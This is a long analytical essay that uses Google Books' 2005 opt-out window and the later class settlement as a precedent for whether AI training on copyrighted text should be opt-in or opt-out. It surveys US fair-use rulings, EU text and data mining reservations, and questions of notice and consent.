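# Google Books' 2005 opt-out window as a precedent for AI training data: opt-in or opt-out by default

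## Google's 2005 offer to publishers and the question it raises for AI training

Google Books, a search service for the text of printed books, launched in October 2004 as Google Print. Publishers sent in some of the books, and Google borrowed others from research libraries and scanned them without asking the copyright owners. Publishers objected to the library scanning. On 11 August 2005, Google stopped scanning library books that were still in copyright. It said it would resume in November and scan all of them except the titles that owners had asked it to leave out by then.

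Companies that train AI models on text face the same question about books, articles and websites. Training runs a large body of text through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts such text well. A company that wants to train on other people's writing can ask each owner first, go ahead unless an owner objects, or go ahead regardless because it believes the law allows it. Google's 2005 offer was an early and very large trial of the second approach.

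A book is in copyright while the law gives the rights holder the exclusive right to copy it, subject to certain exceptions. After that it enters the public domain and anyone may copy it. The rights holder is whoever owns or controls the copyright, which may be the author, the publisher or an heir. An opt-in rule requires a user to get the rights holder's agreement before using a work, while an opt-out rule lets the user go ahead unless the rights holder objects. Allan Adler, a vice-president of the Association of American Publishers (AAP), the US book industry's trade body, gave the owner's view of opt-out in eWeek's *Book Publishers Can't Buck the Web*: "I can use your work until you say I can't." An opt-out window is a fixed period for objecting before the use begins or resumes.

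### Two ways into the index

The Publisher Program came first, and it was opt-in. Publishers mailed books to Google's headquarters in California, where Google scanned them in full and added the text to its search index. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google Expands Horizons With Books* (2004), a publisher could limit searchers to as little as 20% of a book's pages, and Google shared revenue from the advertisements beneath the page images. Publishers also chose which titles to include. Hyperion left out its cookbooks and some reference works, its president told Publishers Weekly for *Google Begins to Push Google Print Program*. Google's own history of the service lists McGraw-Hill, Pearson and Penguin among the first participants.

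On 14 December 2004, Google announced the Library Project, a plan to scan books from the libraries of Harvard, Stanford, the University of Michigan and Oxford, and from the New York Public Library (Google, 2004). Google estimated that these collections together held more than 15 million volumes. Oxford and New York let Google copy only books in the public domain. Wyatt (2005) reported in *Google Library Database Is Delayed* that the other three libraries had agreed to let it copy their entire collections. Many of these books were under copyright. The director of Harvard's library told The Harvard Crimson that only a quarter to a third of the library's books were out of copyright.

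Readers would see much less of these in-copyright books than of the ones publishers had sent in. A search returned a snippet, a few sentences around the search term, along with details of the book and where to find it. *The Google Print Library Project*, an analysis the lawyer Jonathan Band wrote during the 2005 dispute, noted that Google would show at most three snippets from a book for any one term. But Google still had to copy the whole book to make it searchable, and it did so without asking the rights holder first. The rights holder also got no share of advertising revenue unless the publisher moved the book into the Publisher Program.

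To publishers who had just negotiated which titles Google could scan, its library project seemed to undo those agreements. In Publishers Weekly's *AAP Asks for Google Halt* (2005), Adler asked what the point of individual agreements was if Google could scan the same publishers' books without permission through the libraries. Google could now scan a Michigan library's copy of a cookbook that Hyperion had withheld and add it to the index.

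### The offer of 11 August 2005

Google had offered publishers an opt-out, and they had rejected it, before the public heard of it. The Association of American Publishers' *AAP Monthly Report* (2005) gives the publishers' account. In June the association's president, Patricia Schroeder, wrote to Google's chief executive asking for a six-month halt to the project. At a meeting in early July, and afterwards, Google proposed that publishers send it lists of copyrighted books to exclude. The AAP's board replied that this was contrary to copyright law and would heavily burden its members, and it asked for until September to work out an alternative. Google went ahead with its proposal in August.

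In *Making books easier to find*, a post on Google's corporate blog, Google Print product manager Adam Smith (2005) presented the offer as two new features. The first let publishers who belonged to the Publisher Program, or chose to join it, list books for Google to add to their accounts as soon as it scanned a library's copy. Those books would then earn advertising revenue even if they were out of print. The second let "any and all copyright holders", partners or not, tell Google which books they would prefer it not to scan if it found them in a library. To give people time to consider, Google would scan no in-copyright books "from now until this November".

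Google set 1 November as the earliest date it would resume scanning in-copyright books, which made the opt-out window 82 days long. It kept scanning public-domain books throughout. A rights holder could list a book for inclusion and earn money from it, or list it for exclusion. If they did neither, whether from indifference or because they never heard about the offer, Google would scan the book.

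Until August, Google had promised only to remove a book from its index after scanning it, if the publisher asked, according to a news report excerpted in *More on changes to Google Print* (Suber, 2005). Now a copyright owner could stop Google from scanning the book.

The opt-out came too late to prevent the scanning of some books. Google had been scanning at Harvard since early June, with a target of 40,000 books there, and the Authors Guild, the largest society of published writers in the United States, accused it of already reproducing in-copyright works from Michigan's library. Smith told Computerworld that if an owner found that Google had copied a title and objected, Google "will take the title out of Google". He would not say how many books it had scanned. His promise covered only Google's own service, but Michigan's agreement gave the university a copy of every image to keep, according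 to the University of Michigan Library's *UM Library/Google Digitization Partnership FAQ* (2005).

Band complained at the time about confusion in press reports on the project, and it is still easy to mix up the Publisher Program, the Library Project and the pause. The Publisher Program was always opt-in. The Library Project scanned in-copyright books without permission, though from August an owner could keep a book out by asking in advance, and that rule remained after scanning resumed. The pause only delayed one part of the Library Project, which gave rights holders time but still left it to them to act.

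Schroeder judged the three separately. She told Computerworld that Google "did everything right" with the Publisher Program because it had gone to each publisher and asked. She told Wyatt that publishers were "very happy" with the suspension of copying, but she rejected the rule that would apply when the suspension ended.

Copyright holders could still object after 1 November. In a 2006 fact sheet, Google directed them to a web page where they could exclude their titles, with a support team for those who had trouble using it. The date mattered because Google resumed scanning then. An owner who objected in October could be sure that Google would not copy a book it had not yet scanned, but one who waited until the following spring might find that Google had already copied it.

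### The robots.txt comparison

On 12 August, a day after the post, Smith explained where the policy came from. He wrote that Google's web search indexes sites automatically, and that site owners can opt out with a robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which pages not to visit. Similarly, publishers could now tell Google which books not to index.

Band thought the comparison was sound. He argued that search engines copy billions of web pages without express permission, assuming that anyone who puts up a site wants people to find it unless the owner has posted an electronic "Do Not Enter" sign. He reasoned that most authors also want people to find their books, so an opt-out for those who don't was a reasonable way to run a project that he believed the law already allowed. Band represented internet companies and library associations in other matters, but no one in connection with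 Google Print.

In their later complaint, the publishers rejected the comparison with web search. They said website owners had allowed search engines in by choosing not to block them by technical means, and no one had made such a choice about printed books on library shelves. *Search Engine Legality* (2005), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, replied that robots.txt is itself an opt-out, because search engines index any site that doesn't have the file. On that view, a publisher who sends Google no list of books to exclude is in the same position as a webmaster who posts no robots.txt file.

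That reply is right about the web's default, but it doesn't answer the publishers' better point. A site owner has put the text online and controls the server that holds the file, and a crawler can read the file when it arrives. The author of a novel that Stanford bought in 1970 had done nothing to put the text within a search engine's reach, and the book had no place for an instruction to Google. To object, the author had to hear of the project and then write to the company.

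Schroeder objected to this transfer of work. She said in the AAP's statement of 12 August that Google's procedure "shifts the responsibility for preventing infringement to the copyright owner rather than ...". She asked Wyatt how an author was supposed to know that someone was copying his or her work. The board of the university presses' association made the same objection on 19 August, complaining that Google was claiming a right to take others' property unless told "case by case and instance by instance" not to.

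Google answered that it did not need permission. An Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2005) noted that the company called the opt-out clause a courtesy. This matters for anyone who wants to use the episode as a model of consent. Google argued that making a searchable index was lawful whether or not owners agreed, and that it was choosing to respect the wishes of those who objected. It did not argue that owners who kept quiet had agreed. The publishers thought the law required owners' agreement and that silence did not count as agreement. The comparison with websites blurred the issue, because Band's account of web search relies both on the idea that the copying needs no permission and on the idea that owners give implied permission by not refusing.

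### Two lawsuits, and the scanners start again

The Authors Guild and three writers sued Google on 20 September 2005, partway through the opt-out window. They filed a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, and asked for damages and a court order to stop the copying.

The publishers were still talking to Google, but the talks had stalled over whether Google needed permission. On 5 October they received a letter reminding them that Google would resume scanning copyrighted books on 1 November, except any it had been told to exclude. Publishers Weekly described the letter as the final straw for many of them. A publisher that first learned of the deadline from the letter had 27 days to go through its list of titles.

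On 19 October five publishers sued: McGraw-Hill, Pearson Education, Penguin, Simon & Schuster and John Wiley. The AAP coordinated and paid for the case. The publishers wanted a ruling that scanning whole copyrighted books without permission was unlawful, and an order against it, but no damages. *Author's Guild v. Google (8) The Other Shoe Drops* (Scrivener's Error, 2005) reproduces a passage in which they said the law put the burden "squarely" on Google to get permission or leave the books out. They also objected to having to list their works because, according to *Opt Out Plan for Google Library Project Conflicts With Copyright Act* (Warnecke, 2005), they said they had already told Google to copy none of them and that finding the titles in the libraries' catalogues was Google's job.

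McGraw-Hill, Pearson and Penguin were on Google's list of first partners. They had agreed to have their books scanned and searched, with a say over titles and a share of the revenue, so they evidently did not object to scanning and search in themselves. Google's general counsel, David Drummond, replied on the day of the suit that publishers "can easily remove their books from the program at any time". *Publishers join authors in suing Google* (Open Access News, 2005) reprints his reply, which also predicted that the courts would side with Google. The reply did not mention the AAP's suggestion that Google use ISBNs, the identifying numbers on modern books, to work out whom to ask for permission.

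Google kept to its date, and on 31 October Smith (2005) announced in *Discovering hard-to-find books* that the company was resuming scanning. InternetNews' *Google Back in Book Business* named Stanford and Michigan as the collections it would scan. Google would begin with stacks that held mostly older and out-of-circulation books. Smith said the project's focus included "orphaned works", books still in copyright whose owners nobody can find. An opt-out could do little to protect these books, since no known owner could submit their titles.

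The lawsuits lasted far longer than the opt-out window. Google, the Authors Guild and the AAP announced a settlement in October 2008 (Association of American Publishers, *Authors, Publishers, and Google Reach Landmark Settlement*, 2008). In 2011, Judge Chin refused to approve a revised version (*The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, 2011). In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Google's scanning and snippets were fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission (U.S. Copyright Office, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*, 2015).

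### From an index to a model

An AI developer that copied the 2005 design would announce its intention to train on in-copyright books, wait 82 days, accept lists of titles to exclude from any rights holder, and then train on the rest. As with Google Books, rights holders would ask why they should have to do the work of opting out, and the developer would answer that the law did not require it to ask permission.

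AI training would use the books differently, though. Google indexed each book separately, and a search led the reader to that book by name, showed a few sentences from it, and pointed to a shop or library that had it. Training a language model instead adjusts one set of weights on all the texts together, and the model then writes new text, usually without sending the reader to any of the books it was trained on. An author might be glad to be found through a search engine and still object to this. Publishers who did not respond to Google's offer agreed, at most, to an index.

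In 2005 only one company had made the offer, so an owner who wanted out had to send only one list. Schroeder feared that this would not last. "If you allow Google to do it, you allow anybody to do it," she said, adding that owners would find it impossible to defend themselves. Many companies now train models, and an owner who objects to all of them may have to find and answer each one's notice. The first question is whether the use needs consent. If it does, the next is whether an opt-out window can still obtain it under these conditions, or did so even in 2005.

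## Whether the use needs permission at all

An opt-out can play one of three legal roles. A company may think the law already allows its use and honour objections as a courtesy. A statute may allow a use only where the rights holder has not objected. Or the use may need a licence, and the company may treat the rights holder's silence as one.

Google offered the 2005 opt-out as a courtesy. In 2008 it sought something closer to a licence through a proposed settlement of the authors' suit. The settlement would have let Google use its scans far more extensively than search required, in return for payments, and would have covered every class member who did not opt out. The district court refused to approve it. In 2019 the European Union made respecting opt-outs a legal condition in its law on text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of text or data.

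Whether the law requires permission matters most to an owner who objects. If the law allows the use anyway, the objection has no legal force, and the company can stop honouring it whenever it likes. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), the US Supreme Court held that being refused permission does not weigh against a finding of fair use. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to parody a Roy Orbison song, and released the parody after the music publisher refused.

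### The 2015 ruling, factor by factor

The courts took ten years to decide that Google had not needed permission. By then it had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled against the three authors who had appealed. Fair use is a defence in US law, so Google had to prove it. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, considered each of the four factors listed in the statute.

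The court first considered the purpose of the copying. Courts favour a "transformative" use, one that adds something new instead of replacing the original. Leval warned against taking the word literally, since a film version transforms a novel and still needs the novelist's permission. A copier needs a justification for taking from the particular work. Google's was that it gave the public information about the books that nobody could otherwise get, namely which of them contain a given term and how often. Snippets made that information more useful. A searcher interested in Einstein's theories could see from a snippet that the "Einstein" in some book was the author's cat. The authors stressed that Google was a business, but the court gave this little weight because Google's purpose was so different from that of the books.

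The nature of the works hardly affected the outcome. All three authors' books were factual, but Leval wrote that the result would have been the same for fiction.

Google had copied entire books, which the court accepted because a search engine with only part of a book cannot reliably tell a searcher whether a term appears in it. The court then considered how much text the public could see. Google showed at most three snippets for any search term, normally an eighth of a page each, and never more than one from the same page. Repeating the search brought up the same snippets, even from another computer. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, together about 22% of a book. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines may be all a reader wants.

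The authors' lawyers tested these limits by paying researchers to run searches on the three books for weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16% of a text, and most of what they got was scattered fragments. Leval added that a coherent block of 16% would have raised "a very different question".

The last factor is the effect on the market for the original. Leval conceded that snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can read "1921" in a snippet and never buy the biography. But copyright does not cover facts, and the snippets were too small and disordered to replace a book. The authors also argued that Google had taken licensing income from them, and pointed to programs such as Google's own Publisher Program. The court answered that those programs let people read substantial portions of a book, while authors have no exclusive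 right to supply information about their books.

The Second Circuit mentioned the opt-out only when setting out the facts. It wrote that since 2005 Google had excluded any book from snippet view if the rights holder submitted an online form, and it noted in a footnote that some of the plaintiffs seemed to have done so. Judge Leval did not include the form among the limits that kept snippets from replacing books, and he did not mention it under any of the four fair use factors. As far as one can tell, Google would have won without offering an opt-out. The form he described also did less than Google's August 2005 offer, because it only removed a book from snippet view, whereas Google had offered not to scan listed books at all. Since the court held that the scanning itself was fair use, owners had no legal right to prevent it.

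### A website and a library shelf

Ten years earlier, the lawyer Jonathan Band had given the opt-out a larger role. Most of his 2005 defence of Google applied the four factors, on the model of a 2003 ruling that let an image search engine copy photographs and show them as thumbnails. He then turned to his comparison with web search, where he argued that site owners who do not refuse give an implied licence. Band admitted that no court had yet tested this licence, but he thought it might also strengthen a fair-use defence, because courts treat fair use as a rule of reason and consider an industry's normal practice. A search engine that usually respected site owners' refusals would stand a better chance than one that ignored them. On this view, Google's opt-out for books helped to make its scanning reasonable.

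A federal court in Nevada tested the implied licence argument within months, in Field v. Google (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, had put 51 of his writings on his own website and sued because Google's search results linked to stored copies of the pages. He knew that Google made such copies and that a "no-archive" tag would stop it from showing them, but he left the tag out. The court held that he had impliedly licensed the copies. It also found fair use, and counted in Google's favour that it honoured the standard signals site owners use to opt out. An opt-out has rarely, if ever, helped a copier more in an American court.

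The defendant in Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013) was a media-monitoring service that copied news stories from the web and sent excerpts to its paying clients. Meltwater argued that the Associated Press had licensed this by allowing its stories to appear on sites whose robots.txt files did not block crawlers. Judge Denise Cote rejected the argument. A robots.txt file sets out which pages crawlers may visit, but not how they may later use the text. She also objected that Meltwater's rule would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised use, when copiers should have to show that their use is lawful. Publishers had made the same objection to Google's book scanning in 2005. Many of the sites were also run by newspapers that paid to carry the stories, not by the Associated Press.

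A book on a library shelf is closer to the news agency's stories than to Field's web pages, because the library controlled access to the copy and granted it to Google. Even after Google announced its opt-out offer in August 2005, an implied licence would have needed some sign that the author knew of the offer, as Field had known of the tag. Band's comparison therefore holds at most for owners who had heard of the offer and chose to do nothing, and Google could not tell which owners those were. His fair-use argument, which won, did not depend on the comparison.

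AI training data includes text from sites the writer controls and text that other people have posted elsewhere. A blogger who leaves robots.txt open is in roughly the same position as the plaintiff in *Field v. Google*, if the blogger knows that crawlers now collect text for training as well as for search. A novelist whose book someone else has uploaded to a pirate site can't edit that site's robots.txt.

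### American courts on training

The 2015 ruling gives AI developers one strong precedent. Google copied whole books without permission so that computers could process them, and the court ruled that this was fair use. Copyright lawyers call such processing non-display use, as opposed to display use, in which people see the text. The court also took a favorable view of Google's ngrams tool, which counts how often a phrase occurs in books of different periods. A developer can argue that training also extracts patterns from large amounts of text without showing anyone the text.

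But Google's counts and search results told people something about the books, whereas a language model trained on novels can write fiction that readers may buy instead of those novels. Leval justified Google's copying on the ground that it supplied information about the originals, and that reasoning does not obviously cover a model that writes fiction. The Supreme Court has since tightened the first fair use factor in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023). A commercial use that shares the original's purpose will now usually lose on that factor unless the copier has some other good reason for copying.

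In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held in Bartz v. Anthropic that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. The authors who sued did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, and Anthropic filtered Claude's output, which Alsup compared to Google's limits on snippets. He also rejected the argument that model-written books would compete with the authors' own, which he thought no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. But while Google had scanned books that libraries owned, Anthropic had downloaded millions from pirate sites, in addition to buying and scanning printed ones. Alsup held that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and Anthropic later settled that part of the case.

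Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta two days after Alsup's ruling. Like Alsup, he found that the training was transformative and that users could not extract the books. Tests designed to make Meta's Llama models repeat the text recovered no more than about 50 words. But he disagreed with Alsup about the market. A model can produce vast numbers of competing books in a fraction of the time human authors need, and Chhabria thought no earlier fair-use case had involved a technology with a comparable ability to flood a market. The thirteen authors suing Meta had barely made this argument and offered no evidence for it, so Meta won. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and that his ruling did not make Meta's conduct lawful in general.

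Both judges rejected the claim that authors had lost licence fees for the training itself. Chhabria thought this reasoning was circular, because any copier who wins on fair use could have paid for a licence instead.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training dealt with a very different product, a search engine for lawyers built by the start-up ROSS Intelligence. It answered plain-language questions with passages from court judgments. ROSS had asked for a licence to train on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, and according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then trained on some 25,000 memos from a contractor, whose writers had framed many of the memos' questions by copying Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points.

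ROSS lost, first before Judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware and then on appeal, in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Its users saw only judgments, which are not subject to copyright, and never the headnotes, so ROSS displayed less protected text than Google had. It argued in the district court that it had only turned the headnotes into numerical data behind the scenes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that Bibas refused to treat this like the older cases in which judges excused copying as a step towards something different. He found for ROSS on the second and third fair use factors, as Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (2025) records, and for Thomson Reuters on purpose and market, the two that usually decide a case. He also counted against ROSS the harm to a possible market for legal AI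 training data, a kind of loss that Alsup and Chhabria would not recognise.

ROSS had compared itself with Google Books, and one of the sharper criticisms of Bibas is that he hardly explained why the comparison failed. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on the copyright scholar Matthew Sag's website, found the closest thing to an explanation in Bibas's remark that ROSS fetched judgments in answer to questions much as Westlaw does. Thomson Reuters gave a fuller explanation in its appeal brief, saying that Google had shown small, arbitrary snippets that helped customers find the original books (quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*).

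The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026, holding that ROSS had "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to ROSS. The table compares the four cases on the facts that mattered in 2015.

| | Google Books (2015) | Bartz (2025) | Kadrey (2025) | ROSS (2026) |
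|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the copies | Library books | Bought books and pirate sites | Pirate sites | Westlaw headnotes, through a contractor |
| Purpose unlike the original's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protected text that users saw | Scattered snippets | No infringing copies alleged | About 50 words at most, in tests | None |
| Competition with the originals | Not significant | None that the judge thought relevant | Possible, but no evidence offered | Direct |
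| Result | Fair use | Training fair, pirated library not | Fair use on this record | Not fair use |

ROSS's defeat shows that hiding the training text from users is not enough to make its use fair. How the ruling applies to chatbots is less clear. The court pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing new, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected pending AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Markus Brinsa, a consultant who writes on AI governance, argues in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) that the judges cared much more about what the model was for than about the fact that it stood between the copying and the product. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI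 Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use.

Madigan's title probably overstates the danger for a general-purpose model. ROSS copied one rival's product to sell the same service to the same customers, but few of the millions of texts used to train a chatbot come from such direct competitors. A publisher of test-preparation books or a news agency might qualify, if people turn to the chatbot for the same answers. The reasoning could thus make training lawful on some of a model's texts and unlawful on others.

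Thomson Reuters had also refused ROSS permission before it started. On appeal, ROSS cited Campbell to argue that the refusal was irrelevant and that a copier's bad faith has no place in the fair use analysis. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters replied that if bad faith ever mattered, it mattered here. The court's opening summary of its reasons rests on originality, purpose and competition, and does not mention the refusal. If a refusal counts for so little against a copier, it is hard to see why an offer to accept refusals should count for much in its favour. A developer does not need to offer an opt-out if its training is fair use, and gains little from having offered one if the training is infringement, except against owners who, like Field, knowingly chose not to use it.

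### Europe's statutory opt-out

EU law lists specific exceptions to copyright and has no general doctrine of fair use. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market added two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works for any purpose, provided they have lawful access to them.

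The opt-out is in Article 4(3), which applies the exception only if the use "has not been expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner". For material that is public online, the article gives "machine-readable means" as an example. In practice, a company that wants to mine a text must first have lawful access to it, which rules out pirate copies, and then check whether the rights holder has reserved the use. If there is no reservation, the company may copy and analyse the text without paying or telling anyone, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Otherwise, copying without a licence is infringement. Lawyers disagree about what form a valid reservation must take.

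Google's 2005 design had the same default as Article 4, since copying went ahead unless the owner acted. But a reservation under Article 4 removes the company's legal right to copy under the exception, so honouring it is no longer voluntary. The owner does not have to wait for an announcement or respond within 82 days. One reservation also applies to every company that relies on Article 4, while a letter to Google applied only to Google. The directive's preamble suggests that owners can reserve works not available online by contract or unilateral declaration, so a rights holder could in principle reserve a printed novel on a library shelf.

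Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations of rights under Article 4(3) of the 2019 Copyright Directive. Regulators enforce this duty, but an author whose reservation a company ignored would still have to sue for infringement under national copyright law.

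The Act's preamble extends the duty to any provider that sells a model in the EU, wherever it did the training. Google's location helped it in 2005. Band conceded that most other countries might not permit the scanning of a whole library, but argued that this did not matter because copyright is territorial and Google would be scanning in the United States. A developer that trains in California can make the same argument about its copying, but it now needs a policy on rights reservations under EU law if it wants European customers.

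For some years it was uncertain whether Article 4 covered the training of generative models. The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations, and it was drafted before companies sold generative chatbots. The question reached the EU Court of Justice in Like Company v. Google, in which a Hungarian publisher sued over a reply from Google's chatbot that summarised one of its articles. A court in Budapest asked whether such replies communicate the publisher's text to the public, whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception covers it.

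Shanna Hollich of Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a family of open licences, writes in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (2026) that the EU's text and data mining exception allows AI training, but that a model's outputs may still infringe copyright. Training in the EU is therefore opt-out by default, so a company may train on a text it can lawfully access until the owner reserves their rights. The exception does not cover answers that repeat too much of that text.

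Hollich reports that German judges let the non-profit organisation LAION scrape works for a training dataset, while other German judges found that OpenAI infringed by storing song lyrics in its model and by reproducing them. The second ruling depends on memorisation, a model's retention of passages that it can reproduce, and suggests that the mining exception may not cover everything that training leaves in the weights. In India, Hollich reports, ANI Media v. OpenAI ended with the court finding that training is fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use, so an Indian owner's objection may have no more legal force than an American one.

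### Google's position in 2026

Google restated its 2005 position, now for AI, in a June 2026 policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. The company argues that training on publicly available web data is a "transformative, non-expressive use" that fair use should continue to protect, and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery. Although Google considers this use "legally protected", it says responsible developers should give website owners a choice through robots.txt tags. Sites can use Google's own tag, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of the training of Google's models.

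The argument for an opt-out default has the same two parts as in 2005, a claim that the law requires no permission and a promise to respect those who object. So far, Google's legal position has been stronger on books than on training. In 2015, an appeals court agreed that book search needed no permission. On training, Judge Alsup has accepted the claim that no permission is needed, Judge Chhabria thinks that claim will often be wrong, and the only appeals court to rule found against the developer.

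As in 2005, Google pays owners when it needs their cooperation to get the material, and offers an opt-out when it doesn't. Back then, publishers that sent in their own books got a share of advertising revenue, while copyright owners of books scanned from libraries got nothing. Google now reports paying for "access to and delivery of" specialised content that is not public, and testing partnerships with sites whose pages help keep its AI answers current. For public pages that it uses in training, it offers the opt-out tag.

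The new promise also reaches fewer people. In 2005 any copyright holder could opt out by sending Google a list of titles, wherever the books were. Google's 2026 paper gives the choice to website owners. A novelist cannot use the tag on a bookseller's or a pirate's site, just as the Associated Press could not edit the robots.txt files of its newspaper clients. The paper also treats copying as a problem of outputs, where rights holders can report infringing text and have it taken down. This does not help an author who objects to the training.

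The publishers' answer has hardly changed either. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* reports that Digital Content Next, a US publishers' trade group, had recently written to Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages many developers train on, demanding that it stop and telling it that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". In Britain, the competition regulator that month required Google to let sites opt out of its AI search features, to strengthen publishers' bargaining power. This made one of Google's voluntary measures mandatory without any ruling on copyright, though it applies to search features, not training.

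Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that creators can opt out only if they discover that a company is using their work, understand the opt-out tools, and act before the company has absorbed the work's value. This objection would stand even if Google were right about the law.

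## Giving notice and treating silence as permission

An owner who never hears of an offer cannot turn it down. This matters little if the opt-out is only a courtesy, but a company that treats silence as a licence relies on owners having known its plans and let the deadline pass.

Google offered its 82-day opt-out window in 2005 as a courtesy and announced it in a blog post. Three years later, it sought permission from nearly everyone with a US copyright in a book. After a much larger effort to notify them, a federal judge had to decide whether silence counted as permission.

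### What Google asked for in the settlement

The Authors Guild's class action led to a settlement in October 2008. If a judge finds its terms fair, a class settlement binds every member who doesn't opt out by a deadline. After hundreds of objections to the 2008 version, the parties replaced it in November 2009 with the Amended Settlement Agreement (ASA).

According to Judge Chin's opinion, the 166-page Amended Settlement Agreement (ASA) would have let Google continue scanning, sell subscriptions to its database of books, sell online access to individual books and run advertisements on their pages. Google would have deducted 10% of the income for its costs and passed 70% of the rest to rights holders, giving them 63% of the total. A new Book Rights Registry, with equal numbers of authors and publishers on its board, would have kept a database of rights holders and paid them. Google would have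 provided $34.5 million to start the registry and notify the class, and paid another $45 million for books it had already scanned, with at least $60 for each one that a rights holder claimed.

Under the settlement, the default depended on whether a book was in print. Google needed the owner's agreement to show any of an in-print book, though it could process the text without displaying it. It could show and sell an out-of-print book without asking, until the owner told it to stop. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, described this in *The Google Book Settlement As Copyright Reform* as in effect a compulsory licence over millions of out-of-print books, the kind of permission that normally only a legislature can give on owners' behalf. She also objected to the settlement in court on behalf of academic authors.

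An owner who disliked the deal could leave the class and keep the right to sue Google. Those who stayed in could exclude a book from some or all of the uses, or have Google remove a scanned book within 30 days. At any time, owners could also ask Google not to scan a book, and Google would make "reasonable efforts" to comply. Google's lawyer stressed at the hearing that members could change their minds later.

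The parties publicised the settlement far more widely than Google had publicised its 2005 offer. They set up a website and sent more than 1.26 million individual notices, in 36 languages, to copyright owners, potential class members, and authors' and publishers' associations worldwide. Marybeth Peters, who ran the US Copyright Office until 2010, recalls in *The Amended Google Book Settlement* (2011) that the deadline for leaving the class moved from early May 2009 to September after an outcry. Owners therefore had almost ten months from the court's preliminary approval to opt out. Peters also calls the procedure complicated, because owners had to opt out title by title.

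Some 6,800 class members opted out of the settlement. The court received about 500 submissions, the vast majority of them hostile. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the objectors were few in a class of hundreds of thousands or millions of people. Judge Chin considered 6,800 opt-outs an extremely high number. Neither side could know what the remaining class members thought, since silence could mean that an owner welcomed the deal or had never heard of it.

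Several writers' groups, including the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America, argued that the notice was inadequate. Chin disagreed, citing the mailing and the publicity, and found it "hard to imagine that many class members were unaware of the lawsuit". American procedure requires the best practicable notice, including individual notice to members whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort. A settlement can therefore bind an owner whom the mailing missed.

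### Why adequate notice did not save the settlement

Chin nevertheless refused to approve the ASA on 22 March 2011. The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, and a class may give up claims that arise from the facts of its lawsuit. But the ASA also covered the sale of whole books, which Google had never attempted and which its own lawyer conceded it would not have tried to defend. Chin held that this forward-looking part exceeded what a court may approve in a class action.

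The plaintiffs had argued that class actions normally include absent members, and that people who ignore the notice always lose something. Chin answered that they normally lose a claim for compensation over past harm. A customer who ignores a notice about a faulty appliance, for example, forgoes a refund, but authors who ignored the Google Books notice would have been "deemed -- by their silence -- to have granted to Google a license" for future use of their work. Chin agreed with Amazon's lawyer that a copyright owner may do nothing and still keep others from using the work.

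He quoted letters from people who worried about this. Margaret Jane Ross wrote about her grandfather, who self-published his memoir, *Dust and Snow*, in 1988 and died in the 1990s. His three daughters inherited the copyright. She wrote that Google would probably fail to find the publisher and would treat the book as an orphan, although the family knew who owned it. The daughters are unlikely to be on a mailing list of publishers and authors' associations.

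Chin also expected that many authors, including some whose books Google would not scan until years later, would "simply not know to come forward". In *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion*, a post on his blog The Laboratorium, James Grimmelmann, a law professor who had followed the case closely, wondered whether this could be reconciled with the finding of adequate notice. Both can be right if the amount of notice required depends on what people give up by staying silent. One round of letters may be enough to settle a dispute about scans that already exist. But the licence in the ASA would have outlasted many of the recipients, and a lawyer for the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, told Chin that Google's protection would run for about 150 years.

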